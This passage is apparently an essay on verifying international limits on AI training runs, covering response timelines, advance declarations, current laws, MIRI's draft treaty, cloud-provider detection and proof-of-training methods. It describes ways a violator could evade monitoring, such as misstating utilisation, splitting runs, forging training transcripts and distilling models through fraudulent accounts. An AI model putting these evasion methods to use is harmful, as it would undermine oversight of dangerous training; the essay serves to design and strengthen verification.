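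Suppose data arrive weekly, evaluation takes three days, the operator has five days to answer, governments need four days to decide and stopping the chips takes one day. In the worst case, the response takes 20 days. Suppose also that the first sign appears when the run begins, that a checkpoint becomes usable when 80 per cent of training is done, and that the connection is fast enough that copying time is negligible.

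| Run | First usable checkpoint | Result of a 20-day response |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 chips | Day 231 | 211 days to spare |
| 10²⁷ FLOP on 1 million chips | Day 23 | 3 days to spare |
| 10²⁷ FLOP on 1.5 million chips | Day 15 | 5 days late |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 million chips | Day 2 | 18 days late |

These delays are assumptions, but they show where faster work would help. Daily data would shorten the response to 14 days, just enough to catch the run on 1.5 million chips. It would not help with the shortest run, which would end before the operator's five days had passed. For a two-terabyte model, an effective limit of 10 megabits per second on outgoing data would add 18.5 days to the time available in every case. That would be enough to catch even the shortest run, though by less than a day.

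Daley expects governments to argue over how large an undeclared run a verifier must be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly. If a treaty requires the verifier to catch runs a tenth as large on the same chips, the run-length formula means it must also work ten times as fast.

### Models that are usable before the run ends

The 80 per cent in the example may be too favourable to the verifier. Halfway through a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the checkpoint has been trained with about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4's entire training. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months. A developer who takes a half-trained model therefore loses about five months of growth in training compute, and might accept that loss to avoid being stopped.

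A checkpoint from the middle of a run isn't quite as good as a finished model that used the same amount of computation. Developers usually shrink the weight updates towards the end of a run, which improves the model, and then train it to follow instructions. But both steps need far fewer chips than the main run, so the violator could copy the checkpoint and complete them at a smaller site.

There is little public data on how good checkpoints from frontier models are. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two unnamed models on a graph of capability scores from the evaluation organisation METR had the same dates as public models, and took each pair to be different checkpoints of a single pretrained model. The scores within each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the graph's overall rate. This is one reader's inference, and the checkpoints might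 come from the later stages of training, but it fits the idea that a developer loses little capability by stopping somewhat early.

Early checkpoints also create a problem for compute thresholds. If negotiators decide that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could be dangerous and forbid undeclared runs above that amount, a checkpoint with that much training will already exist when a run crosses the threshold. A verifier who can object only then has no time left. Negotiators could set the threshold well below the level they fear. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a feared level of 10²⁷, the 29-day run would cross the threshold on the third day, leaving 26 days for a response. Requiring advance declaration, as in Daley's agreement, would also help, because an undeclared run would be suspicious as soon as it started.

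### Runs that start from an existing model

Much recent progress has come from post-training, the training done after pretraining, which is all that a violator with a strong base model still has to do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, was roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's data that pretraining barely improved between 2023 and late 2025, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5, and that almost all of the progress in that period came from post-training.

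A verifier who looked only for large pretraining runs would have seen little of this. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that limiting pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

The time available to the verifier depends on the size of the additional training. At the example's 40 per cent utilisation, a fine-tuning run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 100,000 chips would take about seven hours, and no process that involves asking questions and waiting for governments could stop it. Reinforcement learning takes longer for the same amount of computation, because generating attempts one token at a time uses less of the chips' computing capacity, and a long task takes a while to attempt however many chips are available. If utilisation fell to 10 per cent, 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning on a million chips would take 12 days instead of three.

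The verifier could gain time by watching the starting model as well as the computation. If existing strong models were under seal, opening a seal without permission would signal a breach before the training began. But seals can't cover openly released models, whose weights anyone can already download.

### Falling compute requirements

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability: Epoch AI estimates that it halves about every eight months, Amodei guesses that it falls about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate threefold a year. At threefold a year, a model that takes 289 days to train on 100,000 chips would take 96 days on the same chips a year later, and 32 days a year after that. Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly gain ranges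 from twofold to sixfold, so training after one year could take anywhere from 48 to 145 days.

The largest data centres are growing too. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion is expected to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight days. If the computation needed for a given capability also falls threefold a year until then, Hyperion would need a little over two days to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today.

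These averages may exaggerate the danger from small secret sites. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A violator with 10,000 hidden chips might therefore benefit less from them than a frontier laboratory. But Anthropic's figures make sites of this size harder to ignore, since 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 289 days. backslashN thinks this is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because chips outside the monitored clusters may already be enough for dangerous work.

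Two sets of figures from autumn 2026 suggest that progress is fast, although neither measures training compute directly. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) studied the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If better algorithms caused the acceleration, the threefold estimate may already be out of date.

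gw offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and made use of computing power it had not been able to exploit before. In that case, much of the acceleration came from larger runs and a one-time recovery, and the computation needed for a given capability may not be falling any faster than before. The published losses can't settle this without the amount of computation behind each model. A verifier planning its deadlines would be safer allowing for the faster rate.

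Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. These are the costs of running models, so training times can't be assumed to fall at the same rate. The fall in cost matters more for what a violator can do with a copied model, because each year the same number of chips can run many more agents of a given ability.

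Smaller models also take less time to copy. OLMo 3.1 Think has 32 billion weights and Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many, yet Stanford HAI reports comparable results from the two on several benchmarks. Under a limit that would make a trillion-weight model take 18.5 days to copy, OLMo 3.1 Think would take 14 hours.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also acquire many of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. By its count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.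 MiniMax generated over 13 million of them, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

Anthropic is accusing competitors here, and it relies on its own analysis of account data and network addresses, with support in some cases from industry partners. According to Just Security, OpenAI also complained, telling a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

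Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to prevent distillation. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens at two bytes per token, all 16 million exchanges would total 64 gigabytes, about 3 per cent of the size of a two-terabyte model. A connection of 10 megabits per second could carry them in 14 hours. A limit strict enough to stop them would also stop the model from serving customers, because the stolen answers are the same kind of data as ordinary ones.

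The result is usually an incomplete copy. The developer needs a reasonably good starting model and chips to train it on. The new model tends to learn the abilities that the collected answers demonstrate, and Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Their operators also used Claude to grade other models' answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning. The collected answers affect the detection window mainly because they can shorten a later training run, by supplying examples that would otherwise have taken a lot of computation to produce.

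Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Someone with access to a prohibited model could start collecting its answers just as quickly, beginning with the first checkpoint good enough to be worth imitating. A verifier who stopped the run before the weights left the facility would still have to find out who had used the checkpoints and what they had saved.

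## Declaring a run before it starts

If an agreement permits some training, a verifier who sees 100,000 chips in heavy use for a month learns very little, because the run may be permitted. The verifier needs something to compare the measurements with, most usefully a plan that the operator filed before the run started. Even a single day of training traffic is a discrepancy if the plan for that site lists only inference, and so is another week of traffic from a run that the plan says should already have ended.

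A declaration also speeds up the response, because the verifier can ask about a specific departure from the plan and the operator has less room to invent an explanation. Even a dishonest declaration is somewhat useful, because the operator must keep the chips, power use and saved records consistent with it throughout the run.

### What a useful declaration contains

| Item | What the operator states | What would be a departure |
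|---|---|---|
| Site and chips | Location, number, type and serial numbers of the chips, and how they are connected | Missing chips, or undeclared chips sharing the work |
| Planned FLOP | The total, the number format and the expected utilisation | A run that continues past its total |
| Architecture and method | Type and size of model, and whether the run is pretraining or a later stage | Traffic or memory use that such a model would not produce |
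| Code, data and starting weights | A commitment to each | A file that does not match its commitment when opened |
| Dates | Start, end and planned interruptions | Heavy computation outside those dates |
| Checkpoint schedule | How often the operator saves the weights, and where it keeps them | A late checkpoint, or an extra copy |
| Amendments | Which changes the operator may make freely, and how it will report the rest | A change that nobody reported |

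Some of these entries constrain one another. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. An operator could declare that run but give its utilisation as 20 per cent. The plan would then last 58 days and look consistent, but the chips could finish the declared work in half that time and spend the other 29 days on a second run of the same size. The verifier therefore has to measure utilisation, or at least know what similar runs achieve.

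The declaration must also say how it counts operations, since chips work faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), counts the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so that a developer gains nothing by switching formats.

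Few large runs go exactly to plan. Chips fail, unstable runs have to go back to an earlier checkpoint, and developers change the data or extend a run that is going well. Start dates move too. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. If every change needed approval, runs would stall. But an operator who could amend the plan at will could explain away any alarm by changing the plan to match the measurements. Scher and colleagues propose that the treaty's technical body approve a set of small changes in advance, and that the developer report each one when making it. Larger changes would need an amendment before they took effect.

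### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a duty to announce training. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or after it becomes known that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission says it expects them to estimate the total before a large pretraining run begins.

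Notice under the Act can thus come before training, but the developer doesn't have to wait for the notice to arrive before starting. The example's 100,000 chips would complete 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days. A developer who settled the size of the run on the day it began could notify the Commission 11 days after it ended and still meet the outer deadline. The notice also contains little to check a run against, because it only has to show that the model meets the condition. Providers must keep much fuller records of architecture, training methods, data, computation and training time, but they hand these to the EU's AI Office only on request.

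Models that never leave the company are a harder case. The Act's duties generally begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, and the preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume this exemption covers everything they keep in-house. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that the company used only internally. A laboratory whose unreleased model writes the code for its commercial products might struggle to argue that this use is not essential to them. But the Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a rival state would worry most about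 those.

The US federal government no longer requires companies to give notice of a training run. For about 15 months, a 2023 executive order required them to report planned and ongoing training above 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The remaining rules and proposals mostly cover finished models.

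| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must provide | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model. The largest developers also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Model report after training, by the time of release. Summaries normally every three months, whatever is training |
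| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Similar documents, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | After training, unless an incident happens during it |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill of September 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Access to the system for testing by the Department of Energy | After training, before release |

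California's law counts a developer as a frontier developer once it has started a run that it intends to take to 10²⁶ operations, so the law can apply from the first day of training. But it doesn't require the developer to file a notice of the run. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the new Congress, according to Parekh. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three further bills that Amodei supports, on export controls and chip security, as ways of restraining China. These bills concern where chips go more than what anyone trains on them.

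### What Amodei's principles would add

The legislative principles that Amodei published in November, as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would have companies complete a risk assessment, including alignment, monitoring and security, each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. The government could block internal training as well as releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, included only blocking or deterring deployment. According to the news site The Decoder, that proposal covered developers who train with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also pass a test of company size. The November principles would likewise apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's summary.

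Parekh describes the new power as close to a licence to train. To use it in time, a government would need to hear about a run before it started, but an assessment due when training commences could arrive on the first day. A risk assessment could also be thorough without including a plan of the computation or listing any chips.

Amodei now prefers blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security to capping the computing power that companies use for research. This makes advance notice harder to use, because nobody can measure a capability before the training that creates it. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capabilities, but they limit FLOP instead for this reason. Under a capability rule, developers could only forecast capabilities in their declarations, and the government would often have to wait for tests on checkpoints before deciding whether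 to block a model. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but expects contested judgement calls, given the state of risk assessment.

Another of the principles would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A regulator can start counting those days only if the training run has a definite end date, which is hard to set for a model that its developer keeps training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor. States could then add stricter duties, such as a full declaration in advance.

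### Thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft sets low limits because it is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No declaration |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Declaration and approval before the start, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
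| Training after pretraining, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The 10²⁴ limit is about a thousandth of the size of the largest runs of 2026. Between 50 and 100 models exceeded it by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, who set it low to allow for improvements in algorithms. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Its head could also change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China.

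With thresholds this low, approval has to come before the run, because the example's 100,000 chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about four minutes. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would submit all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP. Staff of the technical body would examine the data under supervision, with a log of what they looked at and protection against copying. They could refuse the run if the developer gave them too little access. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the developer would have to hand over checkpoints on request.

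The draft would separately require states to register, within 120 days, every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. They would give the chips' location, type, number and connections, and their serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A run's declaration could then refer to hardware that the verifier had already counted.

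### Committing checkpoints to an independent body

Under MIRI's draft, a developer would show its code and data to an international body and hand over checkpoints. Rival states are unlikely to accept these terms for their best models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, also from MIRI, gives a less revealing rule as one example of what states might agree to. Developers would report AI systems during and after training, and would commit every checkpoint and the intermediate training data to at least one independent body.

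At each point in the declared schedule, the operator would save the weights, hash them together with a record of the data used since the last checkpoint, and send the hash to the body, which would record when it arrived. The operator would keep the files, because the body could later pick an interval between two checkpoints and require the operator to reveal the files for it in a secure environment. Recomputation there could test whether training from the first checkpoint on the recorded data produces the second.

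A hash that arrives on 3 March proves that the file behind it existed by then, and a series of hashes shows the order in which the operator committed its checkpoints. But the hash of a checkpoint looks like the hash of random numbers until somebody opens the file. Even if the operator committed every checkpoint honestly, the hashes would not show whether anyone had copied the weights or was also using the same chips for a second, uncommitted run. To rule out a second run, the verifier needs evidence that accounts for the chips' whole capacity.

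A daily schedule of commitments can give early warning, because a missing one shows up the next day, whereas a single report at the end of training would reveal nothing for months. More frequent commitments leave shorter gaps but require more storage. Daily checkpoints of a two-terabyte model over 29 days need 58 terabytes, and hourly ones about 1.4 petabytes, not counting the extra data needed to restart from them. Requiring the operator to keep late checkpoints also leaves more for a thief to steal, and it gives an operator who is breaking the rules a legitimate reason to hold copies.

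### When several runs count as one

When training is split into stages, California's law adds up the computation used on the model across all of them. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would reach the threshold after another 10²⁵. The EU's threshold is also cumulative and, according to the law's preamble, includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

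A model is harder to follow when somebody else continues its training. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies another's model as a provider once it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, a company could use up to 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider, which is 33 times the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The rule may be reasonable for deciding who is responsible for a product, but it would miss most of the training that worries a verifier.

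MIRI's draft instead sets one limit for further training, 10²³ FLOP, however large the original run was. It also counts any training of a model that predates the treaty as further training, so the limit covers openly released models from before the treaty. But the limit applies to each run, and the draft's definitions do not specify when successive runs should be counted together. Inspectors would see each run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse the next in a suspicious series. Smaller runs would need no approval, even though a hundred successive runs just under 10²² FLOP would total almost 10²⁴.

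The cap on unregistered hardware closes much of this gap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, even at an optimistic 50 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers, so the whole series would take two years. A register of chips can therefore limit split runs without anyone having to decide which runs belong together, provided that owners do not secretly connect several small clusters.

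The rule for distillation is harder to set. Regulators could count the computation that produced the stronger model's answers, as the EU's preamble suggests, or also count a share of the computation used to train that model. Counting all of that training would push even small distilled models over the threshold, but if none of it counted, a developer could do most of the training on a model it had already declared and transfer the results to another model with little further computation.

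### What a cloud provider can notice

Developers often rent their chips, so the company that owns the data centre may be able to spot a split run. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare splitting a run to splitting a large bank transaction into small ones to avoid reporting rules. A cloud provider knows what hardware each customer has booked and for how long, how much data moves between the machines and in and out of the site, and how much energy the machines use. Some providers also record how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers do not normally see the customer's code or data.

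The proposed method first sorts jobs by three measurements: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds the limits for all three, and as possible training if it exceeds any one of them. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging single jobs from 10²⁴ to catch the pieces of a larger run. The provider then adds up each customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, along with any parallel jobs that exchanged a lot of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, somebody inspects. To catch runs spread over several providers, the companies would share these records with one another or with a regulator, using identifiers in place of names.

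The speed limit is needed because a developer can split a run into any number of pieces but still wants the model soon. Seferis and Fist would set the limit so that a developer staying below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years gives a limit of about 10¹⁸ per second, or roughly 1,000 of the example's chips at full speed. Many ordinary customers in 2026 would exceed this, so inspectors would face many false alarms. Seferis and Fist accept these in order to miss less, and expect the number of companies involved to be small.

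A customer can also disguise training by adding fake internet traffic or imitating a weather simulation. Seferis and Fist argue that this does not help, because disguises add activity and cannot reduce the operations that training needs. They concede that communication between sites can be reduced. In ordinary training spread over several sites, the sites would exchange roughly as much data as the model contains after every step. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 cut this about 500-fold, though only with models of up to a billion weights on four servers of eight chips each.

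If the same saving worked for a two-terabyte model over 100,000 steps, the exchanges would fall from 200 petabytes to 400 terabytes, or an average of about 1.3 gigabits per second over 29 days. Seferis and Fist expect a provider to notice the exchanges even after a thousandfold reduction, because they would come at regular intervals and a training job normally exchanges nothing with the outside world. Their method would fail if developers could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end.

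Seferis and Fist argue that this method should work, but they did not test it on real jobs. The public records of cloud workloads they found do not represent frontier training. The method relies on identity checks to connect a customer's accounts, so a developer working through front companies would be harder to catch. Most importantly, it needs a provider with no interest in hiding the run. The suspect would be supplying the records if a developer owned its data centres, as several of the largest do, or if a government planning to break a treaty controlled both the customer and the provider.

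## Evidence from the training computation itself

A verifier can test some of an operator's training records by rerunning a small part of the recorded run and comparing the results. This works because a second computer given the same starting weights, data and code will produce nearly the same new weights as the first. The check has to happen during the run to give a warning in time, so the operator must commit to its records as training proceeds.

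### Snapshots, inspections and transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a design that much of the later work builds on. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip pauses the chip, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and hashes the copy. The chip stores the hash, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. At predictable moments, the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.
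2. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
3. For each hash, the operator must supply a training transcript, which consists of the data in order, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints of the run that produced those weights. At first it hands over only hashes of these files.
4. The parties rerun parts of the transcript on a small cluster that both trust and that has no connection to the outside.

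A valid transcript that leads to the weights in a snapshot shows how large the run was and what data and methods it used, and the parties can compare these with the rules. If no such transcript exists, the operator has concealed something about the run.

Shavit wanted physical inspections because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features and make it report false hashes. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that an inspector could see. Inspectors can examine a sample of chips because a large run leaves evidence on many of them. If the owner of 100,000 H100s spreads a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP over 30 days, the run needs about 3,800 chips at full speed. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips will hold at least one, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 3.6 per cent chance of holding evidence. To have a 90 per cent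 chance of finding such a chip, inspectors must examine about 63 a month, or 771 a year by Shavit's calculation. Covering 10 million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

Those numbers are for finding a run within a month of its end. To find one earlier, Shavit suggests inspecting chips continuously and looking for runs at a fraction of the forbidden size, which raises the number of inspections roughly in proportion. Detection could be much faster in the version where chips send their hashes to a server. Each chip would wait for the server's acknowledgement before resuming work, so the verifier could demand the matching transcript the same day and use inspections only to catch tampering.

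The design had two large gaps in 2023. Firmware had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so the parties would have to exempt some chips from logging. There was also no proven way to test whether a transcript was genuine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review, lists the available methods for testing transcripts as still needing research and development.

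### Proof-of-learning and Proof-of-Training-Data

Shavit's transcripts extend proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 for disputes over who owns a model. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the order of the data and the settings. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and measures how far the result is from the recorded checkpoint. Repeating the training rarely gives exactly the same result, so the verifier accepts differences within a tolerance.

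Other researchers soon found ways to forge these records. A forger can construct artificial data that push the weights from one chosen checkpoint towards the next, or falsify a modest share of the checkpoints and hope that the verifier reruns only the genuine ones. Proof-of-learning was meant to stop a thief who wants to spend less than the original training cost, but Shavit points out that someone hiding a prohibited run might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run on a convincing forgery.

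*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal, Proof-of-Training-Data, which requires the trainer to show which data produced a given set of weights. The trainer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier applies three main checks.

One check requires the trainer to derive a random seed from the dataset. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data, so the trainer can't freely choose a convenient starting point. A forger who wants to steer the weights with artificial examples must choose those examples before knowing what the weights will be when each one comes up.

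Another check relies on a model briefly memorizing the data it has just been trained on. The verifier measures how much better each checkpoint predicts a passage than text kept out of training. In experiments with GPT-2 and with two Pythia models of 70 million and 1 billion weights, this advantage was greatest at the checkpoint immediately after training on the passage. The effect was clearer in the larger Pythia model. If a trainer skipped data it claims to have used, the advantage does not jump at the expected checkpoint.

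The verifier can also estimate how much of the claimed data the trainer left out. By definition, 10 per cent of unseen passages fall in the bottom tenth for this jump. If 4 per cent of the claimed training passages fall there, the trainer skipped at most about 40 per cent of them. The test needs only a sample of passages, so the verifier can apply it to every checkpoint and use the third check, rerunning a segment, only on suspicious checkpoints. Choi and colleagues estimate that the test uses as little as 1.3 per cent of the compute used in training.

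A verifier could apply the memory test during a run, as soon as the next checkpoint existed, if the operator opened its checkpoints in time. But the verifier would see the data and weights, and rival states would refuse to allow that outside a sealed facility. The test also looks for data that the operator declared, so the verifier would detect undeclared extra data mainly by rerunning a segment. Choi and colleagues designed their checks to defeat the attacks published by then. They do not claim that the checks are provably robust, and a state could invent other attacks.

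### Why honest reruns disagree

A verifier would rather compare hashes than accept any result within a tolerance, because a forger's false results could fall within that tolerance. But honest reruns on different hardware usually differ in many bits, so their hashes don't match.

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU split them differently. Over many training steps, these small rounding differences grow.

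*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports an experiment in which the same image classifier was trained on three kinds of Nvidia GPU with the same software and random seed. The resulting models had different weights, and their accuracies were 89.9, 90.2 and 90.7 per cent.

Their remedy is to calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer, which removes most discrepancies. A few remain where a value lies very close to a rounding boundary. For example, one chip might calculate 2.4999 and another 2.5001, which would round to the whole numbers 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor copies that choice when its own chip would have rounded the other way.

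With this method, runs on all three kinds of GPU produced identical weights for both the classifier (23 million weights) and a version of GPT-2 (117 million weights). The auditor had to correct at most about 25 roundings per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the GPT-2 rounding log took up about 20 megabytes per step. A dishonest trainer could influence the model slightly by choosing its roundings, but could not hide different data or a larger run that way. The extra precision is the bigger practical obstacle, since developers train large models with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers to save time.

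The other approach is to fix the order of every addition. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), from the company Gensyn, describes an entire pretraining run done this way, for a model with 1.61 billion weights. The team also fixed how the machines combine their results, and made the sequence of training data independent of the number of chips. Anyone can replay a step from a published checkpoint on one ordinary computer and get the same bits as the original cluster. The team published a checkpoint for every 100 steps, along with the data and code, so that many volunteers could check different steps. This shows that exact replay can work for distributed training, although a model with a trillion weights is about 600 times as large.

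Training results are harder to match across different hardware than to repeat on the same kind, so a verifier could avoid much of the difficulty by using the same model of chip as the prover. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports the overhead of exactly repeatable training for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. It was 1.6 per cent per step when the training texts were 2,048 tokens long, and 8.2 per cent at 8,192 tokens. The overhead is higher for some ways of dividing a model among chips, because current software can make the exchanges between those chips repeatable only by giving up 64 per cent or more of the available bandwidth.

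### Finding the first differing step

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for settling disputes between two trainers who run the same program but get different results. A referee with very little computing power can determine which trainer made the mistake without repeating the whole computation.

Suppose both trainers save 20 checkpoints during a run and send the referee a hash of each one. The hashes agree up to the seventh checkpoint and differ at the eighth. Both trainers rerun the training between those two checkpoints, saving 20 more along the way, and the referee again looks for the first disagreement. After a few rounds, only one training step remains in dispute. The trainers then send hashes for each operation within that step, and the referee repeats the first operation whose results differ. The reruns take less than 6 per cent of the original computation,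 and the referee handles only tens of megabytes of data instead of the whole model.

The referee identifies the dishonest trainer if the other is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their hashes match and no dispute arises. Verde also requires exact reproducibility. Arun and colleagues achieved this with their own library of fixed-order operations, but training a 1-billion-weight Llama model with it took 67 per cent longer on an A100 GPU and nearly five times as long on a much weaker T4. Their version ran on single GPUs, and OPEN-1B later extended the library to a cluster.

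The trainers could exchange hashes at every checkpoint, so Verde could find a discrepancy during a run. But the second trainer must repeat the whole run, with access to the data and weights. For a treaty, rerunning randomly chosen pieces in a sealed facility would take less computation, and Verde's search would be used only when a rerun doesn't match the original.

### How many pieces to check

Suppose an operator divides all the work on its chips into equal-sized segments and commits to a record of each. A share *p* of the segments is illicit, meaning that the chips did something other than what the record describes. The verifier reruns *s* randomly chosen segments a day.

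The chance that one chosen segment is legitimate is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *s* segments on one day are legitimate is (1 − *p*)^*s*, and after *t* days it is (1 − *p*)^(*st*). The chance of having found at least one illicit segment by day *t* is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*st*).

If 1 per cent of the segments are illicit and the verifier checks 100 a day at random, the chance that it has checked at least one illicit segment is about 63 per cent after one day and 99 per cent after five.

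A violator could try to avoid detection by using a smaller share of a site. The last column of the table shows how long a 10²⁶ FLOP run would then take at a site with a million of the chips from the earlier example.

| Illicit share of the work | Checks for a 90% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance | Days to reach 99% at 100 checks a day | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 1 | 29 days |
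| 1% | 230 | 459 | 5 | 289 days |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 | 47 | 8 years |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 46,050 | 461 | 79 years |

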